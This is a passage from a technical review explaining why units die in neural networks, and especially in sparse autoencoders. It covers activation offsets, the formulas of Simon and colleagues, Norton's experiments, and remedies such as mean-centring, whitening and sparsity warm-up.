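where μ is a number that measures how strongly the weights affect that component. With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, a component with μ = 1 shrinks to 0.004% of its original size, while one with μ = 0.01 keeps 90%. If most of the new error lies in components with a small μ, the network fails the task within its budget of steps.

The values of μ are closely related to the curvature of the loss, which one can measure in ordinary networks. On the ImageNet pairs, Prakash and colleagues found many curved directions at the start of the 50th task and only a few by the 300th, which they call spectral collapse. Networks with more curved directions at the start of a task also reached higher accuracy on it. For the pixel-shuffling problem, Prakash and colleagues proved that a new shuffle does not make the task harder for an infinitely wide version of the simplified network, so the difficulty must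 come from the weights left by earlier tasks.

One remedy combined L2 regularisation with a reward for high effective rank, and it preserved plasticity on all four benchmarks. The reward for rank alone failed on all four, which suggests that low rank is not the whole problem.

Kastner and colleagues propose a related cause. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and in their networks this imbalance grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. Error signals shrink when they pass back through a weakly stretched direction, so the network is slow to learn a new task that needs that direction. They argue that the imbalance is usually harmless when the task stays the same, because the gradients then stay in the strong directions. But when they deliberately started networks with only a few strong directions, the networks took longer to learn a single MNIST task,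 even though the task never changed.

### Frozen and cloned units

The explanations so far concern how a network gets into a bad state. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) ask why gradient descent does not get it out. They look for regions in the space of all possible weights where the gradient always points along the region, so a network that enters one stays there whatever the later data and targets are. They call these regions manifolds and prove that two kinds exist.

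The first kind comes from frozen units, whose slope is zero on every input. Their incoming weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. The second kind comes from cloned units, which give the same output on every input and receive the same error signal. Their gradients are therefore the same, so each update changes them equally and they remain copies. A layer of 1,000 units made up of 500 cloned pairs can learn no more than a layer of 500 units.

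Both regions are flat, so a step of any finite length along one stays inside it, whereas a step along a curved region could leave it. The result therefore holds for the finite steps of real training. It also holds for momentum and Adam, because both build their steps from past gradients. Weight decay is an exception because it can break some of the symmetries between clones.

Joudaki and colleagues tested the result by training a network, enlarging it with exact copies of its units, and training it further. With plain gradient descent and with Adam, the copies stayed together. Random noise in the gradients separated them. In simple networks, a single noisy step started the separation, even when the noise was 1% as large as the gradient. Vision transformers also left the region after a small disturbance, but they didn't move far from it. Dropout separated the copies too, because it switches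 off random units during training, so two copies are not always active together.

Those noise experiments concern clones. For dead units, the effect of noise depends on how it is scaled. If the noise is proportional to each unit's own gradient, a dead unit, whose gradient is zero, gets none. If it is proportional to the gradient of the whole network, the dead unit's weights drift at random and may eventually reach a setting where some input activates it.

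The theory also suggests why units freeze. A more negative bias makes a ReLU unit more selective, which makes the outputs of different units less correlated. Training that favours varied features can therefore push units towards staying off on most inputs, and some end up off on all of them.

### Whether dead units are the cause

The best evidence against dead units as the general cause of plasticity loss is that networks without dead units also lose plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found plasticity loss with leaky ReLUs, which cannot die, and with five other activation functions. Lyle and colleagues found that leaky ReLUs made the decline smoother in their relabelling experiments but did not prevent it.

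Lyle and colleagues had already tested four possible causes in 2023: the share of inactive units, the size of the weights, the rank of the weights and the rank of the features. They trained 128 agents on simple tasks in which the agent earns a reward for naming the class of an image. At regular intervals, they copied the network and measured how well the copy could learn random new targets in 2,000 steps. Higher values of each measure went with more plasticity in some tasks and less in others. They took this as evidence that none of the four is the cause. Copies from late in training improved more slowly but did not get stuck at a high loss, which suggests a badly shaped loss surface more than a shortage of usable units.

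A factor whose correlation with plasticity changes sign can't be a single cause that works the same way everywhere, but it can still be one of several causes. The later work of Lyle and colleagues contains an example. Growing weights can harm plasticity, but a network whose units have all died gets no gradient, so its weights stop growing. The networks with the worst plasticity may therefore have smaller weights than healthier ones, even though weight growth does damage in other networks.

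The 2024 study therefore treats plasticity loss as the result of several independent causes, each of which can persist after the others are fixed. Layer normalisation keeps pre-activations in a useful range, and L2 regularisation keeps weights small. With both, accuracy tended to improve over a sequence of 20 tasks. But L2 regularisation interfered with learning in the Atari agents, and Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse in their experiments.

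### What changes while an autoencoder trains

The data for an SAE stay the same, but each latent has to work with whatever the other latents leave unexplained, and that changes throughout training. For latent i, the unexplained part of the input is

rᵢ = x − b − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over all latents except i. If dᵢ has length one, the activation that minimises the loss is

zᵢ = dᵢ·rᵢ − λ/2

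or zero if this value is negative. So each latent is in effect learning to predict dᵢ·rᵢ, and this target moves when other latents change.

Suppose an input has x − b = (0, 1) and a latent has decoder direction (0, 1). If no other latent fires, the latent's target is 1. If a second latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) learns to fire on the same input with activation 0.5, it contributes (0.3, 0.4). This leaves (−0.3, 0.6), so the first latent's target falls to 0.6. If the second latent's activation grows to 1, the target falls to 0.2, and with λ = 0.5 the best activation for the first latent is zero. If this happens on every input that used to activate the first latent, that latent dies even though the data never changed.

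There are two reasons to doubt that this moving target explains most dead latents. First, the target usually moves only a little at each step, and gradual change did little harm in Liu and Mou's experiments. Second, hidden units in any network have to adjust to each other, yet the number of dormant neurons fell in the classifier that Sokar and colleagues trained on fixed labels. An SAE differs because its sparsity rule removes weak activations altogether, so a latent with a shrinking target can be pushed to zero instead of settling at a small value. The target can also jump, for example when researchers give thousands of dead latents new weights at once or move the SAE to a changed model.

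Outdated Adam statistics are a more specific concern, because a rare latent has a near-zero gradient most of the time and then a sudden large one. With a batch size of 4,096, a latent that fires on 1 token in 10 million fires about once every 2,400 steps. By then, v, the running average of squared gradients, has decayed to less than a tenth of its value after the last firing. At the default settings, a single firing moves each of the latent's weights by about 3 times the learning rate immediately, and by about 30 times in total as the running average m fades. Nearly all of that movement happens while the latent isn't firing, so no new gradient can correct it. If the weights overshoot, the latent may stop responding to the few inputs that activated it. A latent that fires in every batch doesn't have this problem, because it keeps getting new gradients.

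Growing weights are probably less important. Many SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction, so the decoder weights can't grow. The encoder's weights are limited too, because it has to produce activations of the right size for a fixed input. In the version with free decoder lengths, however, multiplying dᵢ by ten and dividing wᵢ and cᵢ by ten changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the loss doesn't determine the lengths of dᵢ and wᵢ. A decoder direction that happened to become long would turn slowly under Adam.

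Curvature adds little as a separate explanation for dead latents. If a latent is off on every input, small changes to its weights have no effect on the reconstruction, so the loss is flat in those directions. In an SAE on a 512-dimensional layer, each dead latent adds 1,025 flat directions: 512 from the encoder, 512 from the decoder and one from its bias. Spectral collapse would therefore appear in any SAE with many dead latents, whatever caused them.

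The theorem on frozen units fits an SAE better than most of the networks it was meant for. It assumes that a unit stays off on all inputs, and an SAE has no earlier layers that could change those inputs. Cloning is less likely, because random starting weights make exact copies practically impossible. Even the latents in the ultralow-density cluster were not clones in the theorem's sense, because their decoder directions differed, so they received different error signals.

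The table shows how each cause applies to an SAE trained on shuffled activations from a fixed model. "Inference" marks a conclusion that follows from how SAEs work but has not been tested experimentally.

| Cause | Condition it needs | Does an SAE meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs | The data drift during training | No, if the shuffling is thorough | Sokar and colleagues found little effect on dormancy even in agents |
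| Changing targets | Targets change, especially abruptly | Only through the other latents, and mostly gradually | Inference, from Liu and Mou and Lyle and colleagues |
| Targets with a large mean | The mean is large compared with the spread | Yes, on models with a large offset, unless the SAE removes the mean | Simon and colleagues and Norton link a large offset to dead units; the effect on later learning is an inference |
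| Growing weights | Weights can grow without limit | Partly; a fixed decoder length prevents it in the decoder | Inference |
| Outdated Adam statistics | Gradients rise suddenly after a quiet period | Yes, for rare latents | Inference, from Lyle and colleagues |
| Loss of rank and curvature | Earlier tasks leave weights that suit the next one badly | No, since there is no next task; dead latents flatten the loss by themselves | Inference |
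| Frozen units | The slope is zero on every input | Yes, for every dead latent without an extra loss term | Proof by Joudaki and colleagues; Simon and colleagues saw some latents recover through the shared bias or weaker competitors |
| Cloned units | Units share both their outputs and their error signals | Only if someone copies a latent exactly | Inference |

Two of these inferences would be easy to test. If moving targets kill latents, then dᵢ·rᵢ should shrink before a latent dies, on the inputs that used to activate it. This can be recorded during an ordinary training run. If outdated Adam statistics kill rare latents, fewer of them should die when v adapts faster, while common latents should be largely unaffected.

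## Units that are dead before training starts

On models such as AlphaFold3, most latents are dead before the first training step because of where the model's activations lie. Moving targets and outdated Adam statistics can't explain these dead latents, since they can only kill a latent that was alive. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of latents that start out dead. This share depends only on the SAE's settings, the number of test inputs, and the offset γ, which anyone can measure before training.

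### A constant shift and a varying signal

At the start, the biases are zero and each encoder direction wᵢ is a random vector of length one, so the pre-activation of latent i is wᵢ·x. Let μ be the average activation vector. Splitting x into μ and x − μ gives

pᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The term wᵢ·μ is a constant shift, and wᵢ·(x − μ) is the signal, which depends on the input.

Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a shift of +10. The other dimensions add variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, so its pre-activation is positive on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that dimension fire on some inputs and not others. Simon and colleagues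 found this pattern in ESM3 and AlphaFold3, where a handful of dimensions have large, nearly constant values on every token.

The always-on latents are a problem too, because they act linearly. Lyle and colleagues call such units "zombie units".

### From the offset to the share of dead latents

The shift differs between latents because their directions are random. In a space with many dimensions d, the inner product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. For the signal, v is x − μ, which has a typical length of ‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The signal's standard deviation is therefore about ‖σ‖/√d. The ratio of the two is the offset:

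γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

A latent with a negative shift is alive if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one of N test inputs. If the signal is normally distributed, the expected number of inputs on which it exceeds C standard deviations is N(1 − Φ(C)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Simon and colleagues draw the line where this number equals one, which gives

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

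For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent is then dead-by-ReLU if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of latents below it:

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels, so the formula is the same for narrow and wide models. As γ grows, the share approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to rank among the k largest of n. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly change their order, and roughly the same k latents win on every input. The bar for the others is therefore almost fixed. It is the shift that only a share k/n of the latents exceed, which is t_k‖μ‖/√d, with

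t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

A latent never clears this bar if its shift lies more than C signal standard deviations below it. This gives

P(dead-by-TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

The result covers every latent that never ranks among the k largest, including those that are dead-by-ReLU.

For γ = 8, roughly the value in layer 24 of ESM3, with k = 64 and n = 8,192, C/γ is 4.26/8 = 0.53, so Φ(−0.53), or about 30% of the latents, should be dead-by-ReLU. With t_k = 2.42, the share that never enters the top k is Φ(1.89), or about 97%. The difference, about 67% of the latents, have a positive pre-activation on some inputs but never rank in the top k. Testing on 10 million tokens would raise C only to 5.2 and lower the two shares to 26% and 96%, so a longer count would find few of these latents alive.

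The table gives the predictions for the same k, n and N at other offsets. The TopK formula is only approximate below γ = 3, where the threshold varies more between inputs.

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 61% |
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 16 | 40% | 98% |

On ESM3, Simon and colleagues measured 83% of latents dead at the start of training, well below the 97% given by the formula. One reason is that real signals can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a few extreme inputs activate latents that the formula counts as dead. In layer 29, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for normally distributed data. Layer 24 also has heavy tails.

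Replacing 4.26 with 8 lowers the prediction to 92%, so tails of that size would explain only about a third of the gap. The formula also assumes that the threshold is fixed and that every latent has the same signal strength, and neither is exactly true.

### Tests on artificial and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial activations with 50 dimensions, adding a constant to one dimension to set the offset. The share of dead latents always rose with γ. In another test, they kept the mean fixed and varied the spread. The results fell on the same curves, so the ratio of the two matters, rather than either alone.

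They then measured γ and the share of dead latents at initialisation for 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they always rise together, was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. They did not fit the formula to the data. γ puts the layers in roughly the right order, but the predicted percentages can still be inaccurate, as on ESM3.

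A few very long activation vectors increase the measured spread and make γ look smaller than it is. Their length does not affect which latents win, because multiplying a token's vector by ten multiplies all its pre-activations by ten. Simon and colleagues therefore normalised each vector before computing γ, though they trained the SAEs on the original vectors. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without it, layers with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents (rank correlation −0.61).

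### Why training is slow to revive them

Training could in principle undo the shift, because the shared bias b can learn the mean. Simon and colleagues tracked the two kinds of dead latent separately in experiments on artificial data with γ = 20. The dead-by-TopK latents recovered within about 200,000 steps, even with b frozen. Live latents that point along the mean first grow to reconstruct it and later shrink, which lowers the activation other latents need to enter the top k. Some live latents die in the process because their pre-activations drop below zero, so the total number of dead latents falls more slowly. Latents that were dead-by-ReLU from the start depended entirely on b to recover, and none did when it was frozen.

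The bias b learns slowly when the mean is large. At γ = 5 or less, b reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50% to 70% at γ = 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

A change in an encoder weight has a larger effect when the input is larger, so live latents can quickly learn to reconstruct a large mean. The effect of changing b does not grow with the input, and Adam moves each entry of b by only about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, an entry would need more than 3 million steps to reach 1,000.

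The second reason is that once live latents reconstruct the mean, little error remains to push the bias b towards it. Simon and colleagues tested this by freezing everything except b, which reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the latents were also trained, b had reached only 87% after 1 million steps.

Recovery therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have γ ≈ 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead in both. But the mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. An extra loss term for dead latents helps at moderate γ, but it does not make b learn faster.

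### Starting the bias at the mean

Mean-centring avoids the wait by setting b to μ from the start, which makes the pre-activation wᵢ·(x − μ) and removes the shift. In tests by Simon and colleagues, this lowered the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2, where γ is low.

The surviving latents were also better with centring. On artificial data with γ = 40, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent detected reliably. The count was 100 for a centred SAE with 2,048 latents, 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192, and 127 for a centred one with 8,192. They chose these concepts because an earlier protein model represented them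 fairly well, so the counts are more useful for comparing SAEs than for judging how much of ESM3 an SAE captures.

Centring also reduced dead latents in SAEs with JumpReLU. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, it lowered the share of dead latents from 68% to zero. On AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, it removed dead latents only in SAEs with more than 640 active latents per input, ten times the target.

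In four of the 19 models, a few tokens have such long activation vectors that they pull the mean away from the typical token. On three of these models, starting b at the mean left more dead latents than not centring at all. In layer 3 of the vision model DINOv3-B, it raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, is much less sensitive to extreme tokens. Starting b there reduced the share to zero on DINOv3-B and to at most 2.3% on the other three. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default and estimate it from 500 tokens.

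Researchers have not used centring consistently. Bricken and colleagues started the bias at a central point of the activations, and Gao and colleagues also centred, but some later Anthropic SAEs omit this step. In notes from January 2025, Anthropic researchers describe a different method, which uses a sample of data to set each latent's constant cᵢ so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With 1 million latents, each initially fires on 1% of inputs, so about 10,000 are active at once, and training then makes the SAE sparser. A latent with a shift of −10 gets a constant 10 higher. The method requires more than 10,000 latents, since a latent can't fire on more than 100% of inputs.

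The researchers think this step is important for avoiding dead latents, but they did not test it extensively on its own, and their recipe also includes a small penalty on inactive latents. Once training begins, the step may protect latents less well than centring does. Their encoder does not subtract b, so the gradient for each encoder direction still contains the full mean, and a single update can raise or lower a latent's pre-activation on every input.

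### The same offset in game-playing agents

Like an SAE, the first trained layer in Norton's agents takes its inputs from a frozen network, in this case an encoder with random weights. The encoder turns each game screen into 3,136 numbers. It roughly preserves the screens' offset, because random filters act on the average screen and the differences from it in the same way. Pong has a large offset because most of its screen is a bright, constant background. Its median offset after the encoder is 27.5, compared with 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders.

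Norton trained agents with six random encoders, once on ordinary Pong screens and once on screens with the average screen subtracted. Subtracting it lowered the offset from 23–33 to about 0.7, and the number of live units, out of 64, rose from 3–6 to 59–63. None of the agents on ordinary screens reached a training score of 18 in 50 million steps, but all six on centred screens did within 5 million.

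In another test, Norton kept the screens unchanged and added a fixed vector to the encoder's output. Between 56 and 63 units stayed alive when the vector lowered the offset, but only 2 or 3 did when it raised the offset.

The formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that about 44% of the Pong units, or 28 of 64, are dead at the start of training. The agents on ordinary screens ended with 58 to 61 dead units. If the formula holds for these networks, about half of those dead units must have died during training.

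Norton's SAEs on GPT-2 give clearer evidence on this point. GPT-2's activations have an offset of 0.9 at the layer used. Norton shifted them along the direction of their mean to get five offsets, keeping the overall size of the inputs the same. The table shows the median share of dead latents over five runs at a learning rate of 0.001. The last column gives the formula's result with C = 4.56, the value for Norton's 400,000 test tokens.

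| Offset | Dead after training | Dead at the start, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average removed) | 0.0% | 0% |
| 0.9 (unaltered) | 0.2% | below 0.01% |
| 1.8 | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| 3.6 | 83.7% | 10% |
| 7.2 | 99.1% | 26% |

At the two highest offsets, most of the latents that ended up dead were alive at the start, and most of those died by step 50. A large offset therefore kills more latents than the formula alone would predict, and centring can help even if few latents are dead at initialisation. At a learning rate of 0.003, subtracting the mean from GPT-2's unaltered activations cut the share of dead latents from 41% to 0.5%.

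The SAE experiment has a confound. With the overall size of the inputs held fixed, a larger offset leaves less variation in them, so the sparsity penalty becomes relatively stronger and could itself have killed latents. Norton repeated the runs with a penalty matched to the variation, and again with no penalty. In both cases, more latents were dead at the highest offset than at the unaltered one. But Norton had set a rule in advance that the share of dead latents must never fall as the offset increased, and the results broke it by small margins. Without a penalty, many latents were dead even at the unaltered offset, which Norton cannot explain.

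Two tests on the Breakout agents also failed. Norton had required a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower between the offset and the number of live units, but the result was −0.75. Norton had also expected the median number of live units to drop suddenly between offsets of 3.13 and 3.27, from at least 12 to at most 6, but the medians were 11 and 10. Raising the offset still had a large effect. All six agents with unaltered encoders ended with more live units than any of the 24 agents whose offset Norton had raised to 5 or more.

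A more serious problem with the agent experiments is that changing the offset also changed the size of the inputs. In an older Breakout experiment, subtracting the average screen reduced the typical size of the layer's inputs from 0.29 to 0.09. With larger inputs, one training step can change a unit's pre-activation more, so some of the apparent effect of the offset may come from these larger changes. The SAE runs avoid this problem because Norton kept the input size fixed. Together, the two kinds of experiment are good evidence that the offset matters, but the agent experiments alone can't show how much of the effect is due to it.

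Centring helped the agents more in some games than in others. In Breakout, it raised the median number of live units from 16 to 27, but average scores did not clearly improve and stayed about 200 points below those of agents with a trained encoder.

In Pong agents with a trained encoder, training lowered the encoder's offset on ordinary screens from at least 24 to about 0.4, with most of the drop in the first 1.5 million steps. But the model under an SAE is frozen and can't adapt this way, so whoever trains the SAE has to remove the offset.

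### Two meanings of centring

Other work on plasticity seems to contradict these results. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied layer normalisation and found that it prevents dead units mostly through rescaling. Centring, which here means subtracting the average of a layer's pre-activations on each input, does little to prevent them.

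Rescaling helps because it gives dead units a gradient. If a layer divides its pre-activations h by their length ‖h‖ before the ReLU, a change in hᵢ also changes the scaled value of every other unit j, at the rate

−hᵢhⱼ/‖h‖³

With pre-activations h = (−3, 4), the first unit outputs zero, but raising its pre-activation slightly raises the second unit's output at a rate of 12/125 = 0.096, so the first unit still gets a training signal. This signal is often small, but Adam can still change the unit's weights enough to make it active again.

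Lyle and colleagues' finding on centring doesn't count against mean-centring. Their evidence comes from a simulation that uses random numbers in place of gradients. More importantly, it concerns the centring in layer normalisation, which is a different operation. Suppose unit A has pre-activations around −10 on every input and unit B around +10. Layer normalisation subtracts the average over the units on each input, which here is about zero, so almost nothing changes and A stays dead. Mean-centring subtracts each unit's average over the data, which is about −10 for A and +10 for B, so both units then vary around zero and respond to the input.

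Norton compared several of these operations in image classifiers with 256 hidden units, at two settings of the encoder's biases. Subtracting the average over the data kept 170 more units alive at one setting and 185 more at the other. Layer normalisation of the encoder's output helped at only one setting. When applied just before the ReLU, where it can give dead units a gradient, layer normalisation raised the number of live units from 7 to 250 in one case and from 12 to 255 in the other.

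Normalising before the ReLU is less suitable for an SAE because it would discard the length of the input vector, which the SAE has to reconstruct, and make each latent's activation depend on all the other latents.

### When a few directions carry most of the variance

Mean-centring removes the shift, but latents can also start out dead because their signals are too weak. On Evo1, 96% of latents were dead at the start without centring and 73% with it, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four directions, out of 4,096 principal components, account for 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations. Latents that point along these directions have much larger signals, so a TopK SAE keeps selecting them. Many of the other latents respond to the same directions more weakly, so they peak on the same inputs as the selected latents and never outrank them.

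Simon and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective rank. If pⱼ is the share of the variance in component j, the effective rank is

exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Two components with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 1.06. When the effective rank was above 2% of the number of dimensions, centring alone left at most 1% of latents dead at the start, even in the worst layer of each model. Of the eight models whose worst layer was below 2%, five still had more than 20% of latents dead after centring, while the other three had at most 2.3%. A low effective rank is therefore a warning that many latents may start dead, and counting the dead latents after centring shows whether they do.

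PCA whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and scales each component to a variance of one. This left no dead latents at the start of training on any of the models. Scaling each original dimension separately isn't enough, because the dimensions remain correlated. On Evo1, it only lowered the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%.

A drawback of whitening is that it changes what the SAE tries to reconstruct. A direction that originally had 1,000 times as much variance as another now counts the same in the loss. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found that whitening can still be worthwhile on language models. With whitening, a single latent could identify a concept with an accuracy of 0.809, up from 0.754. Two other measures of latent quality did not change significantly, and reconstruction became slightly worse.

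A less invasive remedy changes the SAE's starting weights instead of the data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, vary in fewer directions than other activations. Their effective rank is about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for most other activations. In a set of public SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, layers with lower effective rank had more dead latents. These percentages can't be compared with the 2% limit because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values. The 99% to 1% split above would have a rank of 1.36 on their scale.

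Wang and colleagues' method, Active Subspace Initialization, starts with random decoder directions and projects them onto the main principal components of the activations. The encoder starts as a transposed copy of the decoder, so every latent begins in a part of the space where the data vary. In an SAE with 1 million latents, combining this method with an optimiser that does not update inactive latents reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%. Without that optimiser, many latents were still dead at this size, but reconstruction was better than with an extra loss term that left fewer latents dead.

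Wang and colleagues say they have not established whether low rank causes the deaths. The encoder in their equations does not subtract a bias, so an offset in the attention outputs may also have contributed.

The method is less useful in extreme cases. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues got a low share of dead latents only by keeping one or two components. All latents then start on the same line or in the same plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

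### What to check before training

All of these checks can run on a sample of activations before the first training step. They take little compute compared with training an SAE whose latents turn out to be mostly dead.

1. **Measure the offset.** Normalise each activation vector, then divide the length of the average vector by the square root of the total variance. Norton gives no general threshold for a large offset. The formula predicts many dead latents in a TopK SAE from about γ = 2, and in Norton's SAEs on GPT-2, latents died during training at an offset of 1.8.
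2. **Centre the activations.** Start b at the geometric median of the original vectors, or subtract the median from the data if the encoder does not subtract b. This is worth doing even when γ is small, because it adds no cost during training.
3. **Measure the effective rank after centring.** If it is below about 2% of the number of dimensions, many latents may still start out dead.
4. **Count dead latents in the untrained SAE.** Use at least 100,000 held-out vectors. This count does not rely on the formula's assumptions, so it also catches problems that γ and the effective rank miss.
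5. **If many are still dead, try whitening.** Active Subspace Initialization is an alternative if the loss should stay the same and the variance is not confined to a handful of directions. Then count again.
6. **Save γ and the list of dead latents.** A later count can then separate latents that never worked from latents that died during training.

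## Units that die during training, and the design choices that prevent it

Centring can give almost every latent a healthy start, but Simon and colleagues found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty kills latents even when none are dead at the start. Latents can also die because others crowd them out of the top k. SAE designers have tried to counter all of these causes. Researchers working on game-playing agents use other methods to keep neurons active, though some of these would ruin an SAE.

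### Latents that the penalty silences early

An L1 penalty increases the loss whenever a latent fires, whether or not its output is useful. A new latent has a random decoder direction, so firing usually makes the reconstruction slightly worse, and both the L1 and reconstruction terms push its activation down. If the decoder direction doesn't become useful soon enough, the latent stops firing.

Anthropic's notes from February 2024 use this account to explain why the latents in the ultralow-density cluster have nearly the same encoder direction. Some of the language model's neurons are weakly active on all text. After the encoder subtracts b, each of these neurons has almost the same nonzero value on every token. A weight with the opposite sign to that value works like a negative bias, so every update that makes the latent fire less also pushes these weights further toward the opposite sign.

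Suppose the first input to the encoder is always 1 and the second is either +1 or −1. A latent with weights (0.2, 0.5) fires only when the second input is +1, with a pre-activation of 0.7. If each downward push subtracts 0.1 times the input, or (0.1, 0.1), then after four pushes the weights are (−0.2, 0.1) and the latent is off on both inputs. A latent that starts at (0.2, −0.5) fires only on the other input, and the same number of pushes takes it to (−0.2, −0.1). The pushes make the two encoder directions more similar, raising their cosine similarity from −0.72 to 0.6.

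The constant inputs depend on the data and on b, which would explain why Nanda found the same direction with a different random seed. Anthropic presents the account as a hypothesis, with some experimental support from larger models.

Anthropic also tried a tanh penalty, which levels off for strong activations. It gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity, but the latents were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of inputs. When a latent's activation is near zero, this penalty has the same slope as L1, so it should do nothing to keep that latent from dying.

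### Losing the competition for places

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty pushing activations down, but its latents can still die. Suppose k = 1 and two latents respond to the same inputs, one with a pre-activation of 1.0 and the other with 0.9. Only the first fires, so only the first gets a gradient. If training raises its pre-activation to 1.2, the second latent is further behind, although its own weights haven't changed. The second latent stays alive only if it has the highest pre-activation on some other input.

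A large offset makes this competition more sensitive to the training settings. When Simon and colleagues varied the learning rate, the share of dead latents ranged widely across uncentred SAEs but stayed low in centred ones.

Competition among latents is also stronger when fewer can be active. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs lost latents at a target of 15 active per input. These were a variant of BatchTopK, which selects the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so some inputs get more active latents than others. Plain BatchTopK SAEs also lost latents at this target, but fewer.

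JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents on the same data, and their latents matched the true features about as well as BatchTopK latents did. A JumpReLU latent activates whenever its input exceeds its own threshold, so a stronger neighbour can't directly stop it from activating. The neighbour can still reconstruct the same part of the data, leaving the latent with nothing useful to add.

### Training steps that are too large

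A single training step can also switch a latent off. Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate η, so one step can change the pre-activation on an input x by up to about

η · Σⱼ|xⱼ|

If inputs typically have magnitude 1, one Adam step can change a unit's pre-activation by at most the learning rate times the fan-in, the number of inputs the unit has. With 768 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.77. The pre-activation of a latent whose encoder direction has length one typically varies by about 1, so one step can move it across most of its normal range. Norton derived this rule from Adam's step limit and from other researchers' measurements, which show that weight changes line up with the inputs early in training.

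The rule predicts that doubling the fan-in halves the learning rate at which half of the latents die, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Norton tested this on GPT-2 SAEs and decided in advance to accept an exponent between 0.7 and 1.3. The measured exponent was 0.670, so the prediction failed the test.

Norton then found a flaw in the design, which was that the smaller inputs were random projections of GPT-2's activations while the full-size inputs were in GPT-2's coordinates. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so the choice of coordinates affects training. An input vector of length 27.7 has a sum Σⱼ|xⱼ| of about 768 if it is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, but only 27.7 if it lies on one of them. Inputs concentrated on a few coordinates therefore allow a higher learning rate. When Norton also rotated the full-size inputs at random, the exponent rose to 0.971.

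That correction came after the failed test, so it is weaker evidence than passing the test on the first attempt. The relation was also weaker in SAEs with more than eight latents per input, as many SAEs have. In image classifiers, the exponent was 1.158 with all layer sizes included and 0.923 with the largest excluded.

If the rule holds, the learning rate for a model with 4,096 dimensions should be about a fifth of the rate chosen for one with 768. A large offset may make big steps more dangerous, because when all inputs point roughly the same way, one step can lower a pre-activation on all of them at once. Norton did not test whether the two effects reinforce each other.

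### Sparsity warm-up and other optimisers

Sparsity warm-up starts the penalty weight λ at zero and raises it gradually, so latents can learn useful directions before the penalty is strong. Anthropic's January 2025 JumpReLU recipe raises λ throughout training. *SynthSAEBench* raises it over the first third, and its L1 SAEs had no dead latents, even without an extra loss term. However, their latents generally matched the true features poorly, so warm-up can prevent deaths without producing good latents. It also can't prevent deaths caused by large steps, which don't depend on the penalty.

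The counterpart for TopK is to start with a large k and lower it during training. More latents then fire early on, and each gets some training before the limit on how many can fire becomes stricter. Some practitioners report fewer dead latents with this schedule, but only informally.

Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe also lets latents near their threshold learn from inputs on which they don't fire. The original method uses the approximate derivative to train only the thresholds, while Anthropic uses it to train the encoder as well. This derivative is nonzero only in a window of width 2 around the threshold. Thresholds start at about 1.1, so a latent can initially learn from inputs on which its pre-activation is as low as about 0.1. The recipe adds a small loss on inactive latents, which provides a gradient to those outside the window.

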